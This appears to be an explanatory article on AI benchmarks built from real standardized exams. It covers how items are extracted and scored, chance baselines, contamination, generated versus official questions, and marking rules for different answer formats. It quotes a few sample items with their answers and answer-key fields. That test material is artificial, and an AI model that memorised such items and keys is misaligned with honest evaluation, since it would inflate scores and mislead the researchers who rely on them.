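# Multimodal benchmarks built from real standardized exams

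## What an exam benchmark is and how it tests a model

An exam benchmark is a set of test questions for AI models, taken from exams written for people or from sample questions that an exam body has released. Sources include school-leaving papers, university entrance tests, civil service exams and medical licensing exams. Researchers put the questions to a model, compare its answers with the official key and report the percentage it answered correctly. A prominent early example, *M3Exam* (Zhang, Aljunied and colleagues, 2023), contains 12,317 official exam questions in nine languages, about 23% of which require an image to answer.

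Those questions call for a vision-language model, which is a language model that takes images as well as text. Many papers call this a multimodal large language model, but *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of how researchers test such systems, uses that name for the wider family that also handles video and audio. The model receives a written prompt and one or more image files. In a typical design, an image encoder turns each picture into lists of numbers in the same form that the model uses for words, so that the same network can process both. The model outputs only text, so it cannot tick a box on an answer sheet, and much of an exam benchmark's design works around that limit.

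Each item in an exam benchmark is one exam question with everything needed to answer it, including its options, figures and tables. Two better-known test sets use other sources. MathVista draws largely on earlier datasets, and ScienceQA draws on school science curricula.

### From printed paper to score

APlusPhysics, a tutorial site for the New York State physics course, prints a simple question that makes a good specimen. A diagram shows a light ray reflecting from a plane mirror, and the student has to find the angle of reflection. The answer is 25°, because the angle of incidence is 25° and the two are always equal. The wording contains no number, so everything depends on reading the diagram. Suppose that the printed paper offers four options: 25°, 50°, 65° and 90°. (The third is there to catch anyone who measures from the surface of the mirror instead of from the perpendicular.)

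A benchmark builder starts by collecting exam papers. The New York State Education Department (NYSED) posts old papers from its Regents exams, which the state's high school students take. Its archive page for the *Regents Examination in Physical Setting/Earth Science* has the June 2011 paper with its answer booklet, its scoring key and rating guide, and a chart for converting marks. In NYSED's *Physical Setting Physics* (2009), students record their multiple-choice answers for Parts A and B-1 on an answer sheet and write out Parts B-2 and C in a separate booklet. A builder who wants a computer to do the marking will usually keep only Parts A and B-1. For *EXAMS-V*, Das, Hristov and colleagues (2024) accepted only multiple-choice questions with three to five options and exactly one correct answer.

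Next the builder has to cut the item out of the page. Das and colleagues converted each page of an exam PDF into an image, drew a box by hand around each question with its options and figures, and cropped along the box. The model then gets the mirror question as a single picture, including the words, which is called snapshot input. With separate input, the builder types out the question and its options and attaches the mirror diagram as an image file. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used separate input in *SceMQA* for 1,045 science problems of college entrance level, each with one image. The problems came from online practice materials, not from exams that students actually sat. They also rewrote every formula in LaTeX, a typesetting code that language models read easily.

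A structured record stores each question with its answer. The code repository for *M3Exam* (2023) includes a full example. The question is "Which Civil War event occurred first?", the options run from the battle of Gettysburg to the Emancipation Proclamation, and the answer field contains "2", for the firing on Fort Sumter. Other fields give the language, school level, subject and year (2006), and the "need_image" field contains "no". For the mirror question, "need_image" would be "yes" and the answer would be "1".

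Errors occur at this stage, though not often if people check the items. Das and colleagues had annotators check 50 random items in each of seven languages. They found a Chinese item with an unclear image, another with an unclear question, and an English item whose crop included the printed answer.

The benchmark's builder sends the model each question with a short instruction, usually without worked examples, which papers call a zero-shot setup. The model replies in free text, so a program then has to find the chosen option. If option 1 is 25 degrees, "The answer is (1)", "25 degrees" and a page of geometry ending in "so, option one" all give the same answer, but a crude rule may catch only the first. Das and colleagues told the models to reply in a fixed format with a single field for the answer, and reported that all of them could follow it. Extraction can still fail and lower a model's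 score. Liang and colleagues had two experts sort 150 of the wrong answers given by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of 2023. The six categories were errors of reasoning, perception and knowledge, refusals to answer, mistakes in the benchmark's own annotations, and answer extraction errors.

The score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. Interpreting it requires knowing the chance baseline, the accuracy that random guessing among the options would give. A guess on an item with k options is correct with probability 1/k, and the baseline for a whole set is the average of 1/k over its items. If 60 of 100 items have four options and 40 have five, guessing earns 60 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.20 = 23 correct answers on average. In *EXAMS-V* the baseline is between 19% and 26%, depending on the language, so a score of 30% is only 4 to 11 points above guessing.

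The number of items also affects how precise a score is. A model that would get half of all possible items right in the long run will typically score about 7 percentage points above or below that on a 50-item test, just by chance. On the 4,208 items that Das and colleagues set aside for testing, the typical error is less than one point. They sampled only 20 to 100 items for each pairing of subject and language, so the overall score is much more precise than a score for, say, Croatian chemistry.

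A model may also get the mirror question right without reading the diagram if its training data included the tutorial page, which gives the question, the answer "25°" and the reason for it. The presence of test items or their answers in training data is called contamination. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj point out that many items in the harder multimodal benchmarks come from exams, textbooks or widely available web pages, while the training data of current models is vast and closed to outside inspection. The *M3Exam* repository encrypts its download so that automatic crawlers cannot read it, and gives the password at the bottom of the same page. This may keep the packaged dataset out of a careless web scrape, but it doesn't protect the original exam papers, which remain wherever the exam boards published them.

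### From text-only sets to M3Exam and after

Exams became a standard way to test language models before those models could process images. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a text-only benchmark of 57 multiple-choice tasks in English. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. Some were practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use for admission, and for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others came from university courses or were meant for readers of Oxford University Press books, so MMLU is only partly an exam benchmark.

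In the same year, Hardalov and colleagues (2020) built *EXAMS* from official state exams that education ministries had set for students finishing high school. It has 24,143 multiple-choice questions in 16 languages and 24 subjects. The researchers converted the exam PDFs to text, kept the files that came through cleanly, and used pattern-matching rules to separate each question from its options and answer. Because the benchmark is text-only, they then removed the questions that contained visual information, which they found with a hand-made list of words in each language, such as "map", "table", "picture" and "graph".

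The word list would have removed the mirror question. However, it misses questions that depend on a figure without mentioning one, and it can discard a question about the periodic table that any chemist could answer without seeing the table. Hardalov and colleagues then checked every question by hand and removed about 17% of them. They also shuffled the answer options so that a model could not benefit from any tendency among exam setters to make B the right answer.

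Some exam benchmarks still left out images after models could process them. *TurkishMMLU* (2024), which covers nine high school subjects from the Turkish curriculum, excludes image-based questions to focus on text models.

M3Exam, released in 2023, was the first exam benchmark to be both multilingual and multimodal. The three Ms stand for multilingual, multimodal and multilevel, the last because the questions come from exams at three stages of schooling. By the count in *EXAMS-V*, 2,816 of the 12,317 questions need an image. The rest, more than three quarters, use only text, like the questions in *EXAMS*. Zhang and colleagues found that multimodal models did poorly on complex questions with images, and that even GPT-4 struggled with text in languages that have little training data or do not use the Latin script. These results describe the models of 2023 and are now only of historical interest.

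Images appeared in single-language exam sets before they appeared in multilingual ones. *MLEC-QA* (Li, Zhong and Chen, 2021) contains 136,236 questions from China's National Medical Licensing Examination, with extra materials that include images and tables.

For *EXAMS-V* (2024), Das and colleagues returned to the original PDFs to recover material that *EXAMS* had discarded. They also added exam papers from China and India, producing 20,932 questions in 11 languages, each captured as an image.

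Since then, more benchmarks have appeared, most of them limited to one country, profession or subject. *Kaleidoscope* (2025) is an exception, testing vision-language models on a broad multilingual collection of exams in their original languages. *ViExam* uses only Vietnamese exam questions with visual content and compares models with human test-takers. Giving the instructions in English while leaving the questions in Vietnamese lowered the best models' accuracy by about one percentage point. *M3Kang* (2026) contains mathematics problems in 108 languages, with and without figures, and includes human ratings of their difficulty, so researchers can check whether models fail on the problems people find hard. *EuraGovExam* (2026) uses civil service exams from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the European Union, sorted into 17 professional domains to compare the effect of subject matter with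 the effect of country and script.

### Why test builders turned to exams

The most practical reason to build a benchmark from an exam is that the exam comes with an answer key. Writing thousands of questions and establishing the right answer to each is slow and expensive, and an exam board has already done both. NYSED's *2026 Intermediate-level Science Test Map to the Standards* (2026) lists the type, key, credit and curriculum standard of each released Grade 8 question in a table. Question 49 is multiple choice, with the answer A, and is worth one credit. Question 50 is a constructed response, which the student writes out, so its key can't be a single letter. A benchmark builder can copy most of such a table directly into the benchmark's records.

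Many earlier question sets relied on translations from English or on crowd workers, people whom researchers pay small sums online to write questions. Experts wrote the questions in *EXAMS*, which Hardalov and colleagues present as an advantage over both. Some countries let students take the same official exam in several languages, so *EXAMS* also contains 9,857 pairs of parallel questions, from Croatia, Hungary and North Macedonia. Researchers can use these pairs to test whether a model does worse in Albanian than in Macedonian on the same question.

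Exams also cover far more subjects than most research groups could write good questions on. *EXAMS* includes agriculture, geology and informatics as well as the usual school subjects, and the Polish part of *EXAMS-V* comes from 55 professional exams, ranging from accounting to vehicle servicing.

A parent or a minister can understand what it means for a model to answer 80% of the questions on a school-leaving exam, but would struggle to interpret a score on a purpose-built reasoning task. Hardalov and colleagues go further and claim that expert-written questions make a model's results comparable to those of a top student. Zhang and colleagues argue that human exams measure general intelligence in language models better than other benchmarks do, because they demand a wider range of abilities. Whether exams deserve that much trust as tests of AI is disputed. Even comparing a model's score with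 a student's grade needs care, because a benchmark usually omits the written parts of the exam and reports raw accuracy, while an exam board uses a conversion chart to turn marks into a final score.

A score on an exam benchmark leaves several questions open. Builders take questions from official papers, practice sites, textbooks and older datasets, and it is not obvious which of these should count as real exam questions. Someone has to mark the written answers, or the builders have to leave them out and test a narrower range of skills. The same question may be easier for a model as typed text than as an image of the page. Some questions with a figure might be solvable without it, in which case a high score is weak evidence that the model can interpret images. Old papers are public, and it is unclear how much of the rapid rise in scores comes from memorization. Even if a model passes on questions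 it has never seen, it is unclear what that implies about its abilities outside exams.

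## Real, collected, compiled and generated questions

Almost every question in a multimodal benchmark has one of four origins. Official items come from an actual exam or from samples that the exam body released. Practice items come from textbooks, question banks and learning sites that students use to prepare. Compiled items come from earlier AI datasets. For generated items, a program or an AI model produced the picture or the question.

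"Compiled" fits poorly beside the other labels because it describes how the builder obtained a question and leaves open who wrote it. The compiled benchmark MathVista, for example, contains both school exam questions and questions about bar charts that a program drew, so any single label for its contents would be partly wrong.

Even official items differ in how closely they match the questions used in real exams. For four of its five regions, *EuraGovExam* uses civil service papers that governments have published. For the fifth, the EU, it uses samples from the European Personnel Selection Office, which recruits staff for the EU's institutions and generally keeps its real tests secret. The researchers consider the samples equivalent in format and difficulty, but the office never used them to select staff. The 122 items in *PISA-Bench* come from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds.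 The researchers translated the items so that each exists in six languages, and their translations are not quite the questions that students saw.

Many benchmarks mix official and practice items. *Kaleidoscope* collects 20,911 questions from government websites, question banks and other public collections of teaching material, on subjects ranging from sociology to driving licences. It describes them all as real-world exam questions, which is slightly overstated because a question bank can hold items that no exam ever used. The questions are labelled with source details, a licence and an educational level, so a user could try to separate them by origin.

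A single item can also have two origins. *VRIQ* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, includes some puzzles from public exam material and others produced by Python code. The researchers wrote another group of questions themselves but took some of the pictures from a commercial image model. A question with a human author and a machine-made picture counts as generated under the definition above, though a reader could not tell this from the text alone.

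### MathVista

Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) built *MATHVISTA* to test mathematical reasoning about pictures, because most mathematics benchmarks at the time were text-only. It has 6,141 items from 31 datasets. Twenty-eight of these already existed, and the researchers took at most 400 items from each.

Nine of the existing datasets were about mathematics and supplied 2,666 items. To find more, the researchers went through over 70 datasets for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture, and picked 19 that contained some mathematics. An automatic filter kept questions with a numeric answer or a word such as "most", "total", "half" or "triangle", which left 4,949 candidates. Three experts then voted on each one, with instructions to reject any question that needed only counting, reading off a number, or recalling a fact such as a date. After the vote and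 the limit of 400 per source, 2,739 items remained.

The last 736 items are new. IQTest has 228 puzzles based on figures from online learning platforms, FunctionQA has 400 questions about graphs of functions, and PaperQA has 107 questions about figures in research papers from August 2023. These counts add up to 735, so there is an off-by-one error somewhere. Three reviewers independently worked through the new questions and disagreed on only six answers.

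The limit of 400 items per source means that no source can account for more than 6.5% of the benchmark, so a model can't get a high overall score just by being very good at geometry diagrams or at one style of chart. The sources still don't carry equal weight. The 28 older datasets supplied 5,405 items, an average of 193 each, so many of them fell well short of the limit.

MathVista relies less on multiple choice than most exam benchmarks. Of its items, 3,392 (55.2%) offer options, 3.4 on average and up to eight. The other 2,749 ask for an integer, a decimal or a short list. For the chance baseline, Lu and colleagues guessed at random on the multiple-choice items and left the rest blank, which gave 17.9%. Since blank answers score zero, the guesses must have been right on about 32% of the multiple-choice items (17.9 divided by 0.552). A model that scores 30% overall could therefore be solving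 some items of both kinds by reasoning, or it could be doing little better than guessing on the multiple-choice items and answering a few of the others correctly.

The researchers also set aside a representative subset of 1,000 items, called *testmini*, and withheld the answers to the other 5,141. Results on the two parts are similar; LLaVA, an open model from 2023, scored 26.1% on the subset and 25.4% on the rest. About 31% of the items are at high school level, 11% are at college level, and the rest are elementary or have no grade level. Most of the text is in English, but 6.57% of the questions (roughly 400) are in other languages, including Chinese and Persian.

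The paper's table of its 31 sources lists the kind of picture in each dataset, but not who wrote the questions. The pictures vary widely. CLEVR-Math and Super-CLEVR use software-rendered scenes of simple objects, with questions that require arithmetic about them. FigureQA and DVQA use program-generated charts. Six sources use ordinary photographs, including VQA2.0, a general set of questions about photographs, and VizWiz, which has questions from blind people about pictures they took themselves.

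MathVista's most exam-like sources are four geometry datasets. GEOS, GeoQA+ and UniGeo contain problems from school and exam material, and Geometry3K contains problems for grades 6 to 12. MathVista's other sources include science diagrams for schoolchildren, college science problems, medical scans, scanned documents, and tables.

Synthetic items are a minority of MathVista, and probably a small one. The clear cases are the rendered scenes and the program-drawn charts, which come from four datasets. With a limit of 400 items per dataset, these can supply at most 1,600 items, or 26% of the benchmark. Counting the three other existing chart datasets (ChartQA, MapQA and PlotQA) as generated would raise the ceiling to 2,800 items, or 46%, though ChartQA, at least, uses charts from real publications.

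### ScienceQA

ScienceQA is one of MathVista's 31 sources, so scores on the two benchmarks are not fully independent, although ScienceQA accounts for at most 400 of MathVista's items.

*Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, a set of 21,208 multiple-choice questions from elementary and high school science curricula. Its three subjects are natural science, social science and language science, and one of the questions is "Which sentence uses a metaphor?" Pan Lu is the first author of both papers, which is why the two benchmarks resemble each other in places, including in how online workers were recruited for a human comparison.

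According to the appendix, the researchers downloaded the questions from IXL Learning, an online platform where education specialists curate exercises for schoolchildren. The questions follow California's content standards. The researchers used simple rules to split each page into question, hint, picture, options, answer, lecture and solution. They then removed duplicates, faulty questions and questions with only one option. If a question had several correct options, they kept only one correct option, and they shuffled the order of the options.

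ScienceQA consists of practice items from a single website. Nobody sat these questions as an exam, and they didn't come from textbooks, although later papers sometimes suggest a textbook source. *EuraGovExam*, for example, describes ScienceQA and two other benchmarks as drawing on textbook diagrams and subject-specific visuals.

ScienceQA is also smaller than its question count suggests, because only 9,122 of its 21,208 questions are distinct. The researchers had already removed duplicates, so the repeats must share their wording and differ in the options, the passage or the picture. For example, "Which sentence uses a metaphor?" works with any new pair of sentences, and a practice site needs many such variants so that a child can repeat a skill. ScienceQA covers 379 skills, with about 56 questions for each. In MathVista, 4,746 of the 6,141 questions are distinct, or 77%, compared with 43%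 in ScienceQA.

Of ScienceQA's items, 10,332 (48.7%) come with an image. About 7,400 of the images are diagrams and about 3,000 are natural images such as photographs. Another 7,188 items have only a question and its options, with no image or passage. GPT-3, which cannot process images, reached about 75% on the whole test set when given short machine-written captions in place of the images. Some papers report accuracy only on the items with images, under the name ScienceQA-IMG. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) quotes a score of 92% on this subset for the 2023 model CogVLM. A ScienceQA score is hard to interpret unless the paper makes clear whether it covers the whole test set or only the items with images.

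The questions are short and easy to guess. They average 12 words, against about 59 in MMMU, a college-level benchmark. Just over 52% have only two options, 24% have three, 23% have four, and the remaining 1% have five. Random guessing should therefore score about 40% (0.52 ÷ 2 + 0.24 ÷ 3 + 0.23 ÷ 4 + 0.01 ÷ 5). Lu and colleagues ran random guesses over the test set three times and got 39.8%. Most of the material is for grades 3 to 8, and only about 10% is for high school.

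ScienceQA also differs from exam benchmarks in its purpose, which was to teach models to write out their reasoning. The researchers therefore set aside 60% of the questions for training. About 84% of the questions come with a lecture (a passage of general background), and about 90% with an explanation of the answer. Exam boards rarely publish such material for each question, and most exam benchmarks have only an answer key.

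### How well the labels fit

"Synthetic" hardly fits ScienceQA, since people wrote its questions to help children learn. The best argument for the label is that the questions repeat a fixed sentence with different options, as a question-writing program might. But the paper does not mention such a program, and repetition alone does not make human-written questions synthetic.

The table sets both beside *EXAMS-V*, whose questions Das and colleagues cropped from exam papers.

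| | MathVista | ScienceQA | EXAMS-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 28 earlier datasets, plus 736 new items | Practice items from one learning site | School and professional exam papers |
| Size | 6,141 | 21,208 (9,122 distinct) | 20,932 |
| Items with an image | All | 48.7% | All, because each question is itself an image |
| Answer types | 55.2% multiple choice, 44.8% a number or list | Multiple choice, 2 to 5 options | Multiple choice, 3 to 5 options |
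| Languages | English, with 6.57% in others | English | 11 |
| Chance baseline | 17.9% | 39.8% | 19% to 26%, depending on the language |

A score of 45% is 27 points above guessing on MathVista but only 5 points above guessing on ScienceQA. On EXAMS-V, the margin is between those two.

Other papers use the labels loosely. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes MathVista as placing mathematical problems in charts, diagrams and synthetic scenes. This is an accurate list of picture types, but a reader could easily take it to mean that MathVista as a whole is synthetic. The description of *PISA-Bench* contrasts its real PISA material with the "synthetic or English-only content" in many existing datasets. These are unrelated complaints, since an English-only benchmark can consist entirely of official material.

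*EuraGovExam* has a comparison table with a "Real exam" column, where MathVista gets "Partial", which is fair, and MMMU gets a full tick, which is harder to justify. The table also lists MathVista as having one language and one script, although it also has Chinese and Persian questions.

Yue and colleagues built MMMU to measure expert-level ability, and they saw college exams as a natural starting point because colleges use them to evaluate skilled adults, but their sources were broader. More than 50 university students collected questions in their own fields from major textbooks, online sources and lecture materials, and wrote new ones where necessary. The paper describes the result as questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. Its summary statistics break the questions down by difficulty, answer type and image position but not by origin, so the shares of practice items and student-written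 questions are unknown. The real exam questions came from individual colleges, not from a national body that set them for a whole cohort of candidates.

The students started with about 13,000 questions for MMMU and finished with 11,550, of which 94% are multiple choice. The researchers left out law and linguistics because too few questions in those subjects used pictures, and removed about 10% of the questions as too easy. They also advised the students to prefer questions whose answers appeared elsewhere, such as at the back of the book, in the hope that a model would be less likely to have seen question and answer together. Lecturers setting an exam wouldn't make these choices, so although MMMU resembles a college exam in content, its difficulty depends partly on how it was built.

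The difference between MMMU's tick and MathVista's "Partial" is therefore one of degree. Both are built around school or college material, but MathVista adds photographs and generated charts, and MMMU adds newly written questions. The label alone can't support claims that depend on the questions' origin, such as a comparison with students who sat the exam. Those claims need the paper's account of how the builders collected the data.

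### Generated questions against exam questions

To generate the mirror question, for example, a program picks a random angle of incidence, say 37°, draws the ray and the mirror, fills in a fixed sentence and stores 37° as the answer. It can also calculate the trap option, the angle from the surface, as 90° − 37° = 53°. Each new run produces another question with almost no extra work.

*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) generates its questions from 18 small visual games. For each game, a generator picks a legal position at random from a set range, then produces the picture, question and answer together from that position. A separate solver or checker uses the same position to confirm the answer. If a puzzle is supposed to have only one solution, the checker looks for others.

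Errors in the answer key are therefore much rarer in generated benchmarks than in hand-built ones. Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes on MMMU and traced 2% to errors in the benchmark's own annotations. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026), a set of generated puzzles, lists known answers, unlimited scale, adjustable difficulty and exact reproducibility as advantages of generating questions.

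Control over the picture also lets the builder make matched pairs, which are two items identical except for one feature, so that any difference in accuracy must come from that feature. The program could draw the mirror twice with the same ray, marking the angle from the perpendicular in one version and from the surface in the other. If a model gets only the first right, the builder knows what it has misunderstood. Two questions from different exam papers differ in wording, subject, layout and difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate a cause.

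Generated questions can be produced in unlimited numbers, which allows more precise scores. For a model that gets half the questions right, the typical chance error is about 4.5 percentage points on the 122 items of *PISA-Bench* and half a point on 10,000 generated items. A builder can also use the same rules to generate a new test if the old one leaks.

Generated questions can also provide an unlimited supply of training data. *SPHINX* (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025) generates 25 types of puzzle from tiles, charts, icons and geometric shapes. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, got 51.1% of them right, well below the human result. The researchers then trained models on such puzzles by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer. The models' accuracy rose substantially, and their scores on other visual reasoning benchmarks also rose.

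That carry-over is encouraging, but it also means that a developer can prepare a model for a generated test without using any test items. Liu and colleagues released 23,893 game items for training and built their 1,000 test items separately, using different random seeds and layouts and removing near-matches. But the games have the same rules in both sets, so training on the released items still prepares a model for the test. An exam board's next paper at least has new questions, written by people trying not to repeat themselves.

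Exam questions cover a broader range than generated ones. Someone has to write a program for every type of generated question, and the method suits tasks with rules that a computer can check, such as mazes, grids, charts and geometry. Writing generators for 18 games or 25 puzzle types is a large effort, while MMMU covers 30 subjects and 183 subfields. It is hard to imagine a generator for questions about the meaning of a political cartoon, which appear in ordinary history exams.

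Expert wording is a subtler advantage of real exam questions. A program can reproduce a trap like the 65° option in the mirror question only after a person has thought of it, and a good examiner knows hundreds of such traps. Exam questions also come with human results for comparison, because people have already sat them. The builders of a generated test have to recruit volunteers, who may not try as hard as someone whose university place is at stake.

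Critics of generated items also doubt that skill at toy puzzles indicates much about other skills. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving 25 vision-language models their 1,000 game items and 400 "real-world" items. The real-world items were questions about photographs, videos and multiple views of a scene, mostly from existing benchmarks. The two sets were matched on four abilities: fine-grained perception, spatial reasoning, reasoning under constraints, and planning a sequence of moves.

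The models' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.935, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall score, 69.8%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 59.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with 53.7%. Stronger models have come out since. Of the 22 models whose weights anyone can download, 16 scored below 30%.

The games separated the models more clearly than the real-world items did. On constraint reasoning, the best closed model beat the best downloadable one by 39 points in the games and by about 16 on the real-world items. On planning, the gap was 20 points in the games and only 1 on the real-world items. This is a strong argument for generated items when a benchmark is meant to tell good models apart. But part of the gap could reflect how much each developer trains on puzzles, which can't be determined from the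 scores alone.

The correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because the 25 models range from very small ones to the most expensive systems on sale, and almost any two reasonable tests would rank such a mixed group similarly. The agreement is weaker among the top models. On fine-grained perception, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the games (53.9% to 36.0%) but lower on the real-world items (57.0% to 66.0%). Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, got only 20.8% on the perception games, but its 59.0% on real-world perception was higher than the scores of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. A generated test can separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two strong models will do better on a real picture.

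Liu and colleagues also showed four of the models a solved game before each real-world question. This helped several of them with constraint reasoning but hurt all four on fine-grained perception, so what the games and the real scenes have in common differs from one ability to another.

Benchmark builders can get some of the control of generated items by varying questions that people wrote. DynaMath, as described in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, tests models on versions of the same problem with different pictures and numbers. *MathSight* (2025) presents university mathematics problems with the original figure, a hand-drawn copy and a photograph in turn, keeping each problem the same. This produces matched sets without the need to write new problems.

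MathSight takes its problems from private documents supplied by a partner company and argues that no model can have seen them in training. That may be too confident, because a private document can contain a problem that also appears in a public textbook. Outsiders also cannot trace the questions to their source, as they can with a published exam paper.

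## Question formats and how the answers are marked

A typical exam combines multiple-choice questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, short written answers, calculations with working shown, and perhaps an essay. Benchmark builders who want instant scores usually keep only the multiple-choice questions, as Das and colleagues did for *EXAMS-V*.

Some benchmarks keep more of the exams' question formats. MULTI (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has about 18,400 Chinese questions from online exams and quizzes and from the internal exam papers of several universities. About 76% have one right option, 12% have several, 8% are blanks to fill in, and 4% ask for a written answer of more than ten words. The researchers changed the format of some questions to make them harder, so this mix is partly their own. SceMQA (Liang and colleagues) has 845 multiple-choice questions and 200 that need a constructed response.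 MMSciBench (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 3,467 choice questions and 1,015 open ones in high school mathematics and physics, all curated by schoolteachers. MDK12-Bench, a larger set from school exams, also mixes formats.

### One right option

*EXAMS-V* uses a fixed reply format, which is one way to find out which option a model picked. For ScienceQA, Lu and colleagues took the option most similar to GPT-3's output, so even a confused reply counted as a choice. Ye and colleagues found that none of their models followed formatting instructions every time. They therefore used an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, whether the final answer in each reply matched the key.

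Over a fifth of MULTI's single-answer questions have only two options, which raises the chance baseline for that format to 30.8%. A guesser can do better still when the correct answer appears more often in some positions than in others. On MULTI's two-option questions, the correct answer is A 57% of the time. On its driving-test questions, always choosing the most frequent answer scores 42.8%, compared with 35.8% for random guessing. Shuffling the options removes that advantage. MMMU-Pro lowers the chance baseline by increasing the number of options from four to as many as ten.

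Single-choice questions are marked only on the chosen answer, so a model that misreads the diagram but picks the right letter gets the same mark as one that solves the problem.

### Correcting for guessing

Test designers have an old formula for removing the share of a score that guessing would explain. Suppose a test-taker can solve a share s of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If the chance baseline is c, the accuracy a will be

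a = s + (1 − s) × c

because guessing adds a fraction c of the unsolved questions. Rearranging gives

s = (a − c) / (1 − c)

The corrected score is accuracy minus chance, divided by one minus chance. It is 0 when accuracy equals chance and 1 when every answer is correct.

Two old results illustrate the correction for chance. GPT-3 scored 75.17% on ScienceQA, where chance is 39.83%, so its corrected score is 35.34 / 60.17, or about 59%. GPT-4V scored 42.78% on *EXAMS-V*. If chance over the whole test set is 23.62%, its corrected score is 19.16 / 76.38, or about 25%. It would be 29% with the lowest baseline for a single language (19%) and 23% with the highest (26%).

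The correction never changes the order of two models that answered the same questions, since it shifts and stretches all their scores in the same way. It can change the gap between scores on different sets of questions. In ScienceQA, GPT-3 scored 78.09% on language science and 70.87% on social science, a gap of 7 points. Many of the social science questions have only two options, so chance is 46.13% there, against 29.25% in language science. The corrected scores are 69% and 46%, a gap of 23 points.

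The formula is based on the crude assumption that test-takers either solve a question or guess blindly, which is rarely true. Someone who can always rule out two of four options and then guesses between the other two will score 50% on average and get a corrected score of 33%, without having fully solved any question. Trap answers have the opposite effect, because a model that always picks them scores below chance and gets a negative corrected score. GPT-4V scored below chance on the single-choice questions in MULTI's hard subset of 500 questions, with 5.3% against 28.0% for random guessing. The researchers had deliberately favoured questions that GPT-4V answered badly, so the result mostly reflects their selection and is weak evidence of GPT-4V's ability.

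### Several right options

A question with several right options is much harder to guess, at least under strict marking. With four options there are 6 ways to tick two, 4 ways to tick three and 1 way to tick all four, so a guesser who knows that at least two are right has a 1 in 11 chance. If a single right option is also possible, there are 15 combinations. (Ye and colleagues use 1/16 for this case, which counts ticking nothing as an answer.)

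Zhu and colleagues also marked these questions the way the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, does. A candidate gets one point for each correct option ticked, but zero for the question if any ticked option is wrong. If the answer is A, C and E, "AC" earns two points out of three and "BC" earns nothing.

This rule rewards caution. On a four-option question with k right answers, one option ticked at random is right with probability k/4 and, if right, earns one of the k available points. The expected share of the points is therefore (k/4) × (1/k) = 25%, whatever k is. Under strict marking, the same guess earns nothing when at least two options are right. In MULTI, VisCPM, a small early model, got no question of this type fully right but still earned 27.7% of the points, about what one random tick per question would earn.

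Results for two of the strongest models that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2024 show how much the format and the marking rule matter. Both are now well behind the best models. All figures are percentages.

| | One right option | Several, with partial credit | Several, all or nothing | Blanks | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 30.8 | 22.5 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 83.5 | 84.7 | 78.1 | 35.1 | 19.5 |
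| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.3 | 76.8 | 64.9 | 62.6 | 14.6 |
| Human experts | 91.4 | 81.1 | 70.3 | 83.4 | 46.4 |

Under either marking rule, Qwen2-VL-72B beat the human experts on questions with several right options. These make up 12% of the questions but carry 26% of the points, because Zhu and colleagues add up points across the whole benchmark and a question with three right options is worth three points.

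### Blanks, numbers and short answers

The main advantage of fill-in-the-blank questions is that guessing gains a model almost nothing. They are usually marked by exact match, where a program compares the model's answer with the key character by character. For the mirror question from the first section, the key would be "25°", and the program would mark "25 degrees" wrong. A benchmark's builders can list several accepted forms, as Zhu and colleagues did, but some correct answers will still be written in a form that nobody listed.

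On MULTI, Qwen2-VL-72B led Gemini 1.5 Pro by 9 points on single-choice questions but trailed it by more than 27 on fill-in-the-blank questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the models' weakness on blanks to correct answers written in a form that the marking program rejected. The gap between the two models therefore reflects both subject knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, and it is unclear from the scores how much each contributes. Qwen2-VL-72B would have looked clearly better if MULTI had left out the blanks, as most exam benchmarks do.

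Liang and colleagues avoided some of this in *SceMQA* by using rules to extract the multiple-choice answers and GPT-4 to mark the constructed responses, which are mostly numbers, single terms or yes/no answers. GPT-4V scored 60.83% on the multiple-choice questions and 36.00% on the constructed responses. The multiple-choice questions have four or five options, so correcting for guessing lowers that score to between 48% and 51%, which accounts for 10 to 13 points of the 25-point gap. The rest could be because the options help in other ways, such as letting a model check its calculation against them, or because the constructed-response questions are harder.

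Weak models did unexpectedly well on the constructed-response questions in biology. InstructBLIP-7B, for example, got 38% on them but 6% or less in the other three subjects. The most likely reason is that many of the biology questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing would get about half of those right even though the format is open.

Ye and colleagues found gaps of similar size on *MMSciBench*. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 68.82% on choice questions and 46.50% on open ones, and GPT-4o got 57.51% and 28.47%. When they subtracted the chance baseline from each choice score, the advantage of choice questions shrank, and in mathematics it often disappeared. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on mathematics choice questions fell from 63.16% to 39.29%, below its 47.29% on open ones. They suggested that the options in mathematics might be misleading the models.

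I would not draw that conclusion from these numbers, because subtraction is only half of the correction.

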